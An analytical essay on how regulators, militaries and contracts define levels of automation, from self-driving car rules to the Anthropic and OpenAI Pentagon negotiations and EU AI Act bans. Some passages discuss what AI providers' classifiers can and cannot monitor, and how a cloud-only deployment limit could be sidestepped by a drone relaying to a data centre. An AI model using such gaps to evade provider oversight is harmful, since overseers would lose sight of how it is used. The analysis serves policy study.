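Suppose a lorry has stalled ahead on a motorway. The driver of a Level 2 car should be watching the road and should brake if the car doesn't. A Level 3 car has to detect the lorry on its own, and its driver may be reading email, provided they can take over when the car alerts them.

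A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may have the same cameras and computers. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts a duty from the driver to the system, and the manufacturer decides when to make that change. Canellas and Haga point out that the standard's levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and reflect what the manufacturer intended.

### How regulators used the levels

California requires a permit to test or deploy cars at Level 3 and above on public roads, but not at Level 2. This gives companies a reason to stay at Level 2. In December 2016, when the state's rule set roughly the same threshold without using level numbers, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous because a person had to monitor them constantly. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona.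 Tesla later told the state that its software for driving on city streets was Level 2. That software can steer through junctions and stop at traffic lights, but the driver is officially supposed to supervise it at all times.

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, defines its scope more carefully. UN officials introduced it as the first binding international rule on Level 3 cars, but its requirements don't depend on the level number. They apply to a system that keeps a car in its lane for long periods without further input from the driver. At first the system could run only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

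The regulation specifies what happens when the system needs the driver:

1. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.
2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car makes the warning more insistent after at most four seconds.
3. If there is still no response, the car slows down with its hazard lights on and stops. It must normally wait at least ten seconds from the first request before it begins to do so.

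At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. The system must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. A recorder logs each request for the driver to take over and each takeover.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the level numbers. Under the act, a car drives "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This definition is close to the line between Levels 2 and 3, but it is based on what the person has to do.

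### How long people take to take over

Ten seconds is enough for most people to put their hands on the wheel. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer if they were holding a phone or tablet. But individual times vary widely. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening.

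A driver could also satisfy Regulation 157 by touching the wheel within three seconds and still be steering unsteadily half a minute later. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a stretch of automated driving.

Better software may make it harder for drivers to take over. *From Here to Autonomy* describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Drivers also get little practice if they have to take over only once in two years.

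Regulation 157 partly compensates for this by requiring the car to stop if the driver does nothing, whereas under a veto rule for weapons, the strike goes ahead if the operator does nothing. If drafters borrow one thing from the regulation, it should be this default of stopping, so that an autonomous weapon would have to hold its fire when the operator doesn't respond to a request for a decision. For defence against incoming missiles, the safe default may instead be to fire.

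### The name "Autopilot"

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California with Autopilot on. Tesla said that he knew the system wasn't perfect and that the crash could only have happened because he wasn't paying attention. Canellas and Haga count five fatal Tesla crashes by early 2020, all at Level 2. They argue that the company could have foreseen them, because engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor a machine attentively for long periods. Level 2 requires the driver to do whatever the system can't and to take over immediately when needed, but it doesn't specify how the car should help.

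The name "Autopilot" suggested a higher level of automation than the one Tesla had assigned to the product. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 48 percent of people asked about the name thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system. For four rival names, the figure was 33 percent or less. The US road safety regulator closed an investigation in April 2024 and similarly found that the name could lead drivers to expect more than the system could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

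The Level 2 label has not fully protected Tesla from liability either. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a woman's death in a 2019 crash, though the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. The British act lets ministers reserve particular terms for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving.

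Military labels could mislead in the same way. A program at Level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale only suggests actions, but staff may treat its suggestions as orders, as they reportedly did with Lavender.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon "levels of autonomy". Its reviewers had read many department-funded studies and found them of little help for design. They thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with the operator. They also objected that a single level can't describe a whole mission, because a drone may navigate by itself while a person controls its weapon, and the division of work may change between take-off and attack.

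The board proposed looking at each design in three ways. The first is to examine who does what at each rank, from the sensor operator to the mission commander. The second is to follow how the work shifts during a mission. The third is to list the trade-offs the designers made, such as giving up the ability to cope with surprises in exchange for precision in familiar situations.

It argued that the military used autonomy too little, partly because the word made commanders imagine computers out of control. It was not trying to restrain autonomous weapons. Its complaint that levels don't help engineers matters less to lawmakers, who need to define a category rather than design a system. But its observation that one system can be at several levels at once is a serious problem for any ban on systems above a given level.

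*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had defined rigid levels of automation for their pilots. Several dropped the levels because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that don't fit a single scale from less to more automation. The paper also notes that J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. A car's SAE level therefore doesn't cover everything that can take over its brakes or steering.

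### The defenders' reply

Defenders of levels have mostly responded by applying them to smaller parts of a system. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of U.S. Air Force chief scientist Mica Endsley, uses six levels, from fully manual to fully autonomous. It assigns a level to each function, and that level can change during a mission. Its example of full autonomy is a safety device on the F-16 fighter that takes the controls if the plane is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot on board. A law against "fully autonomous military aircraft functions" would ban this safety device.

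The same document reports that software can bias people toward an action by recommending it first, and that software works much better when it criticises a plan the person has already made. No scale of automation levels captures this distinction, so an army could adopt the second arrangement without changing level.

Researchers also disagree about whether levels predict anything. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends a model whose best-known prediction is the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. The main evidence is an analysis of 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of these included participants who were not students. Across those four and their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators, routine performance improved with more automation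 in one study, declined in another and showed no relationship in the other three.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that their critics did not properly test the prediction. Their point is reasonable, because the effect concerns failures and most of those five studies measured only normal operation. The dispute matters for law because a ban on automation above a given level is based on the assumption that higher levels are more dangerous. That assumption has some support if the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms and cockpits, but otherwise the level may be a poor guide to risk.

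*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises a wider debate among specialists about levels of automation. Endsley still found the levels useful but wanted a model that covered more of the design, while Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Sheridan, quoted in EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines.

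A statute needs to classify systems, so Cummings's view allows some use of levels in law. Each level would have to stand for duties that the law spells out, and someone other than the manufacturer would have to check that they are met. Regulation 157 mostly works this way. A treaty that banned "weapons above Level 5" without listing the duties would let each army decide the level of its own weapons.

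### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a general-purpose model, that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. Researchers have proposed several scales for agents, and the scales measure different things.

In 2025, K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, defined by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable model can work at a low level. They also suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run, which would avoid the problem of levels being "assigned, rather than measured".

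Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, calls other software and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Their 2025 paper argues that nobody should develop agents at this highest level. That is an awkward place to draw the line, because ordinary coding assistants now routinely write and run code. The ban would cover an assistant that does this on a sealed test computer, but not an agent that can only choose whether to fire a weapon or wait.

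Also in 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel avoided this by rating agents on four scales: autonomy, ability to affect the world, complexity of goals, and range of tasks they can handle. The general-purpose model in the imaginary operations centre would get a different result under each proposal.

| Proposal | What it measures | The operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user's role | Fourth of five levels, since the officer approves |
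| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over the program | Probably a middle level, since the model uses other software but writes no code |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four separate properties | Limited autonomy, but a large effect on the world |

Only the last of these covers the most worrying feature of the operations centre, which is that its output can kill people. A ban on agents would therefore need to specify what the agent can affect as well as how freely it acts.

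*Designing by Degree* returns to the older tradition with a scale for uncrewed naval vessels. The scale extends an eight-level NASA one by stating at each level whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. Naval experts evaluated three designs and preferred the one that used different levels at different stages of a decision, much as Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed in 2000.

An agent's level can also change after its maker has sold it. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for permission before many actions unless the user turns the requests off. New users let it take every action without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had partly replaced approving actions in advance with supervising the agent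 as it worked. A certificate based on the product's default settings would not have reflected this change.

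## Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon: use limits in contracts

A model's supplier can also write limits on the model's use into the contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated such limits with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Both companies wanted to prevent the use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans and in autonomous weapons. The department signed with OpenAI and excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic had insisted on naming the forbidden uses itself, whereas the terms OpenAI accepted mostly refer to the law and department policy.

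### Anthropic's two exclusions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

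Anthropic has worded the two exclusions in different ways. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing, calls them "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the company's chief executive, calls them "fully autonomous weapons" and "mass domestic surveillance". Surveillance "of Americans" would include an American student in Paris, while "domestic" surveillance would include a French student in Boston. Amodei does not explain how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass".

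He does define fully autonomous weapons, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". By this definition, a drone that picks its own targets but that an operator can stop may not be fully autonomous, although the Pentagon's directive would class it as an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's category was therefore probably narrower than the Pentagon's. Its rule was stricter, however, because the directive allows such weapons after a senior review and Anthropic would not have allowed Claude in them.

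Amodei defended the exclusion of fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models are not reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on reliability. He defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also had a technical concern, quoted by the California court, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

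### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told Pirate Wires (2026) that when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of uses that Anthropic's terms prohibited, including planning missile and bomb strikes. He said he then tested the terms against imagined emergencies. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while the people there are asleep, and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond.

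Michael said that Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drones and suggested he call each time he needed one for the missiles. Anthropic called this "patently false". Michael concluded that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people might need.

That is a good argument against listing scenarios one by one, but a weaker one against exempting whole classes of use. The Pentagon's directive already exempts some defensive weapons. A contract could also have exempted defence against incoming missiles and drones, which would have covered both of Michael's examples without any phone calls.

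An "all lawful uses" clause needs no exceptions because it doesn't define any uses. It forbids only what the law forbids, and American law contains few specific limits on autonomous weapons. The main rule is the directive, which the department wrote and can change.

The talks broke down over surveillance. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in The Atlantic and The New York Times, describes the last day, February 27. The Pentagon was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened its commitments in earlier drafts. But it still wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, in return for a binding promise not to analyse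 the commercial data. The Pentagon refused.

Michael told Pirate Wires it was "nuts" that his department could not buy databases and scrape the internet when AI companies do both themselves. He also insisted that mass surveillance was not the department's business. Both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance because they disagreed about whether studying purchased records counts as surveillance. The phrase "all lawful uses" would have settled that disagreement in the Pentagon's favour, since buying the records is generally legal.

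### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI announced its own deal that weekend. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also published part of the contract. The main clause begins with a permission and then adds limits.

| Phrase | What it rules out | What it may leave open |
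|---|---|---|
| "for all lawful purposes" | Illegal uses | Everything else, unless a later phrase forbids it |
| "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Uses that break such protocols | Whatever the department's protocols allow |
| "independently" | A model that runs a weapon with nobody involved | A model that runs it while an officer can press "stop" |
| "direct autonomous weapons" | A model that tells the weapon what to attack | A model that finds and ranks targets for another program, which then chooses |
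| "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Uses for which some other rule already requires human control | Every weapon for which no rule does |
| "assume other high-stakes decisions" that need human approval | A model that takes over a decision reserved for a person | A model whose advice an officer approves in 20 seconds |

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, commented on the word "direct". According to The Decoder's summary of her argument, under that wording OpenAI could accept its model as part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model did not make the final decision.

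The condition about human control matters most. Jeremy Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it cancels most of the limit before it, because it still allows any use that breaks no law or policy.

Another problem with the wording is that the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", not control over each shot. Read literally, the directive may not "require human control" of an autonomous weapon, and the limit would then never apply. A judge might well read the phrase more generously and treat required judgment as a form of control. But it is odd for a company to make a red line depend on a term that its customer has avoided in its own rule.

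The clause makes a breach of military policy a breach of contract as well, and OpenAI says it could then end the agreement. Without the clause, a supplier might have no remedy if officers ignored the directive.

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The first version of the contract barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Almost any internal rule counts as a constraint, and data that a broker sells to anyone may not count as private. On March 2, 2026, OpenAI published additional language, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

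The new language is stricter than Anthropic's in two respects. It omits the word "mass", so it could protect a single person, and it explicitly mentions purchased data, the issue on which Anthropic's talks had failed. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. A limit on who may use the services is much easier to check than a limit on what they are used for.

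But the words about intent leave a large gap. Suppose an analyst buys a month of phone locations for an American city and asks the model to find anyone who met a foreign agent. To answer, the model traces the movements of 200,000 residents. The analyst meant to find the agent's contacts and could argue that any tracking of the others was incidental. American surveillance law has drawn this kind of distinction for years. Under one programme, agencies may not intentionally target Americans but may keep many messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets.

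An AI agent widens the gap because it can choose its own steps. It might look up the residents' purchases as well, without anyone intending it to. Anthropic was worried about this kind of unintended collection, which a ban on intentional surveillance doesn't address. The contract could instead have limited what the model may do with records of Americans, for example by forbidding it to build profiles of people no analyst had named.

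The addition also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". This could mean that the law already imposes the ban, or that the ban covers only what the law already prohibits. Neither company's terms protect foreigners living abroad from mass surveillance, a longstanding concern among American allies according to experts at the University of Oxford (2026).

### Whether a contract can fix today's rules

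A limit that refers to law and policy may change when they do. OpenAI says its contract avoids this by referring to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so its models must stay within current standards even if the government later relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said it had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

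Howard and Versweyveld reply that American courts would read the words differently. They cite six Supreme Court cases and draw the closest parallels with two. In the first, a railway gave a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court refused to enforce the old agreement. The second, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), involved savings banks whose contracts required them to obey all applicable statutes and regulations. The Court read this to include laws that Congress passed later.

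Howard and Versweyveld add that lawyers use a "freezing clause" when they want only the laws in force at signing to apply. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements. The published parts of OpenAI's contract do not contain one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that such a clause would bind the US government.

They are probably right about OpenAI's wording, but their cases don't show that a contract can never be stricter than the law. In the railway and savings bank cases, a new law took away what a contract had promised. A looser policy on autonomous weapons would not force the department to use OpenAI's model in those weapons. The department could promise not to do so even if the law later allowed it, and Congress would still be free to pass any law it liked. Anthropic's exclusions worked this way because they named the uses and didn't depend on policy.

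OpenAI's best evidence is a sentence that cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023. Howard and Versweyveld think that sentence only describes the directive. Even if it does bind the department to the 2023 version, it covers only the verification and testing of weapons. The department would have to keep testing to the 2023 standard but could still reduce the human role.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". Three months after OpenAI signed, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Suppose the update removed the requirement of human judgment for drones that fly beyond radio range. On OpenAI's reading of the contract, its models still could not be used to direct those drones. On the other reading, they could be used immediately, and nobody would have to tell OpenAI. Both readings rest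 on the excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish, and other parts of the contract might say more.

### Keeping the model in the cloud

OpenAI supplements the clause with other measures. Its models run only in data centres, not on "edge devices" such as drones. The company runs its own safeguards there, including programs called classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the department.

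These measures partly replace a definition of use with a limit on deployment. If a model can't run on a weapon, the company may not need to agree with the Pentagon on what "autonomous" means. A supplier can also check where it has installed a model far more easily than it can check what officers do with the model's answers.

The method depends on OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". This is true of some weapons. A drone has to carry its own software if jamming cuts its radio link, and an interceptor may not have time to exchange data with a distant computer.

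Other weapons can tolerate a delay of several seconds. For example, a drone could circle over a valley and send a picture every ten seconds to a data centre, where a model replies "attack" or "keep looking", and the drone acts on the reply. A satellite link might add half a second and the model a few more, but that delay wouldn't matter if the target were a parked lorry. No model runs on the drone, yet the drone and the data centre together select and engage targets without anyone approving the strike. Under the UN drafts, they could count as one weapon system.

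Anthropic considered the same arrangement during its talks and rejected it. According to The Decoder, the company reasoned that drones can reach cloud data centres through networks, and that the Pentagon is moving computing power closer to the fighting. An AI model that makes battlefield decisions from a server in Virginia raises the same ethical problem as one running in the war zone.

A cloud-only rule may even restrict the wrong weapons. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers more than eight kilometres in five seconds, so the rule hinders missile defence, where Michael's case for automation was strongest. It does much less to prevent a slow search for vehicles or people. A model in the cloud could also write a smaller targeting program for the drone to run without a connection. OpenAI's claim is therefore too broad, and prevention depends mostly on its safeguards and staff.

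### What a provider can see

Anthropic could see almost nothing of how the military used Claude. The California court found that the company had no access to the department's prompts and no way to alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. The limits existed only in the contract, and if an officer had broken them, Anthropic might have learned about it only from news reports.

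OpenAI should see more, because it runs the safeguards itself, and it expects to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But a classifier can check only the model's inputs and outputs, and most questions about human control depend on what happens to the output afterwards. Suppose the imaginary operations centre asks a model to rank twelve vehicles by threat. The request looks the same whether an analyst will spend an hour reviewing the answer or a program will send the top-ranked vehicle's coordinates to a launcher.

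A provider could look for indirect signs. If requests arrive every two seconds all night and each needs only a one-word reply, probably no person is reading the answers. An engineer with security clearance could ask the officers, although clearance for one programme doesn't give access to others. To check compliance with its red line on weapons, OpenAI would need to know which other systems receive the model's output and which of them can fire. The company hasn't published any contract term that entitles it to this information.

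### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If Congress permits a kind of weapon and the president orders it, it seems strange for a company's terms of service to prohibit it. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a rescue, for example, needs to know beforehand that the software will work.

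Anthropic never claimed a right to make military decisions. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes the exclusions as "high-level usage areas" unrelated to individual operations. Refusing to sell something for a purpose also differs from forbidding that purpose, since the customer can buy elsewhere. Suppliers of physical equipment routinely set limits on use. For example, a helicopter's manufacturer states how much it can lift, and nobody regards that as making military decisions.

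The comparison fits the weapons exclusion well. Whether Claude can tell a tank from a tractor is a question of fact, the company that trained it has relevant evidence, and better test results could end the disagreement. Amodei would have strengthened his case by stating an acceptable error rate. The surveillance exclusion is harder to defend on these grounds because it rests mainly on the view that the law is out of date, which is a question for legislatures.

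The effect of a company's refusal also depends on competition. When Anthropic was the only company with a frontier model on classified networks, its refusal had nearly the effect of a government policy. By February 2026, Hegseth could tell the company that he had many other suppliers, which weakened the complaint about a "veto".

Suppliers should be free to refuse either use, but private contracts are a poor substitute for legislation. Their terms differ between companies, the public usually can't read them, and a company can give up a limit in the next negotiation. The bills before Congress would at least apply to every supplier's model.

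### The designation and the two rulings

Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it did not accept all lawful uses by February 27. When Anthropic refused, he designated it one under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

On August 27, 2026, the California court struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. She also said the department may choose any AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

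The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It also treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as a risk, because they had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. The California court had examined one such incident, at a public health agency, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model.

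Unclear wording also counted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit cited a dispute over whether the exclusions covered Claude's use in an overseas operation. The dispute had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. According to Pirate Wires, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive afterward asked Palantir how Claude had been used. Anthropic denies that it was objecting, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. A more exact definition might have made the question unnecessary.

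Both rulings let the department insist on its own definition of acceptable use and switch suppliers if one refuses. Only the appeals court's ruling also lets it bar its contractors from using that supplier's products in their work for the department. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear it.

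## The EU AI Act and open-weight licences: banning a model, a deployment or a workflow

A contract like OpenAI's or Anthropic's binds only the parties that sign it, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a law that applies to suppliers and most professional users across its member countries. Article 5 bans practices that the EU considers unacceptable, such as scoring people for their social behaviour and then punishing them in unrelated parts of their lives. The original bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the act prohibits uses or practices rather than technology itself, and that the bans can also cover general-purpose systems.

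### Three acts and a stack of conditions

Nearly every ban in Article 5 covers three acts. A company *places a system on the market* when it first makes the system available commercially in the EU, whether or not it charges and whether customers download the system or reach it online. It *puts a system into service* when it supplies the system to a customer for first use, or starts using its own. *Use* covers everything after that. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the word to include misuse. The provider, which develops and markets the system, is mainly responsible for the first two acts, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work, is responsible for the third.

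An employer who runs emotion-reading software on staff therefore breaks the law whether or not the supplier's terms forbid it. By contrast, the ban on police identifying people in public in real time, for example by their faces, covers only use. A company may still sell the police such a system, because the act allows them to use it in a few cases, such as searching for a missing person.

Each ban also has several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them, so every added condition gives a supplier another way to stay outside the ban. China's definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has the same structure. A company that breaks one of the EU's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission says in its guidelines that the bans should be read narrowly,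 although it reads several of their key words broadly. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's highest court has the final say.

### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5 forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The table shows how the guidelines interpret the ban's main terms for workplaces.

| Words of the ban | What the Commission includes | What it leaves out |
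|---|---|---|
| "infer" | Concluding from a frown that an employee is angry | Recording that the employee frowned |
| "emotions" | Intentions and "attitudes" as well as feelings | Pain and tiredness, so a lorry may warn a drowsy driver |
| "workplace" | Any place of work, including video calls and job interviews | Customers at the other end of a phone call |
| "medical" reasons | Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions | Looking for signs of burnout or depression |
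| "safety reasons" | Detecting dangerous levels of stress in someone who handles chemicals | Protecting a shop against theft |

The Commission says the ban covers only software that infers emotion from biometric data, such as a face, a voice, a posture or a typing rhythm. Software that judges the tone of a written message therefore falls outside the ban. The ban itself doesn't contain this condition. The Commission takes it from the act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term that the ban doesn't use, so a court could decide that the ban is broader.

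This condition works badly for a general-purpose model that handles both sound and text. Suppose a call-centre manager uploads a day of recordings and asks which employees seem fed up. The manager has broken the law if the model judges the employees' voices, but probably hasn't if it transcribes the calls and judges only the words. The manager may not know which method the model used, and the employees get the same bad report either way.

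The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also finds it unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool that mainly transcribes meetings.

The same call centre may lawfully use the same software on its customers. According to the guidelines, it may also use the software on employees for their personal training, as long as the results never reach the people who decide on promotions. To enforce this, an inspector has to find out whose voice the software analysed and who saw the results, which examining the model would not show.

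### Crime prediction based "solely" on profiling

Another ban covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if they do so "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. It does not apply to software that supports a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

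In this ban, "solely" concerns the evidence behind a prediction, rather than whether a person took a real part in a decision, as it does in the EU's privacy law. One of the Commission's examples of a prohibited system bases its scores only on age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. That system is unlawful even if a police officer carefully reviews every score. Adding a token fact wouldn't make it lawful either, because any other elements have to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

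The ban still leaves out a lot:

- Maps that predict where burglaries will happen, unless the system uses a neighbourhood's score to rate the people who live there.
- Predictions about companies.
- Predictions of minor administrative offences.
- Checks that a business runs to protect its own interests, such as looking for financial irregularities among its customers.

"Already" is the most useful word in the exception because it requires the facts to come before the software's assessment. Police who suspect two people of planning a robbery, because they discussed buying guns online, may use AI to analyse the movements of their cars. They may not start with a score and then look for facts to support it. The rule suggested earlier for military targets requires an officer to record a reason independent of the software. It would be stronger if the officer had to record that reason before seeing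 the software's assessment.

One of the Commission's examples shows how the exception could weaken the ban. A judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may use a risk tool trained on factors such as age group, income and employment. The judge has facts about the alleged crime, but the tool's score may barely reflect them. If the judge nearly always follows the score, the suspect's income could matter more than the evidence. To prevent this, the guidelines require trained reviewers who understand automation bias, but the experiments on that bias give little reason to expect training to be enough.

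### A model with no particular purpose

Much of the AI Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This concept works for a program that only sorts job applications, but it is of little use for a general-purpose model, whose provider may advertise that it can help with almost anything.

Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose systems should therefore do more than describe a purpose. They shouldn't release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be directly used, in a prohibited way. They should also build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse where feasible and proportionate, exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and give customers suitable instructions.

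These duties are much weaker for bans that depend on context. The European Commission accepts that a provider whose model can recognise emotions may not know whether a customer is using it at work, or whether the medical exception applies. The provider may have to rely mostly on its terms and instructions. It must act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system, but it shouldn't monitor everything its customers do.

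A second set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, which are legal if the provider and deployer meet certain requirements. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*). Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that a broad disclaimer would not be enough to avoid this.

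The law firm DLA Piper (2026) emphasises the customer's role instead. Since customers decide what to do with a general-purpose tool, a customer who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The two accounts are compatible if responsibility depends on what the original provider allowed. A provider that advertises its chatbot for everything is responsible for high-risk uses from the start. If the original provider clearly and consistently ruled out recruitment, and a shop then uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, the shop becomes the provider.

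Under Article 25 of the act, a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then share technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. But it need not share any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop would then have all the duties of a provider without much of the information it needs to fulfil them.

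No such transfer is needed for a prohibited purpose. If the shop uses the chatbot to judge how nervous applicants look on video, the shop directly breaks the ban on use.

### The 2026 ban on fake intimate images

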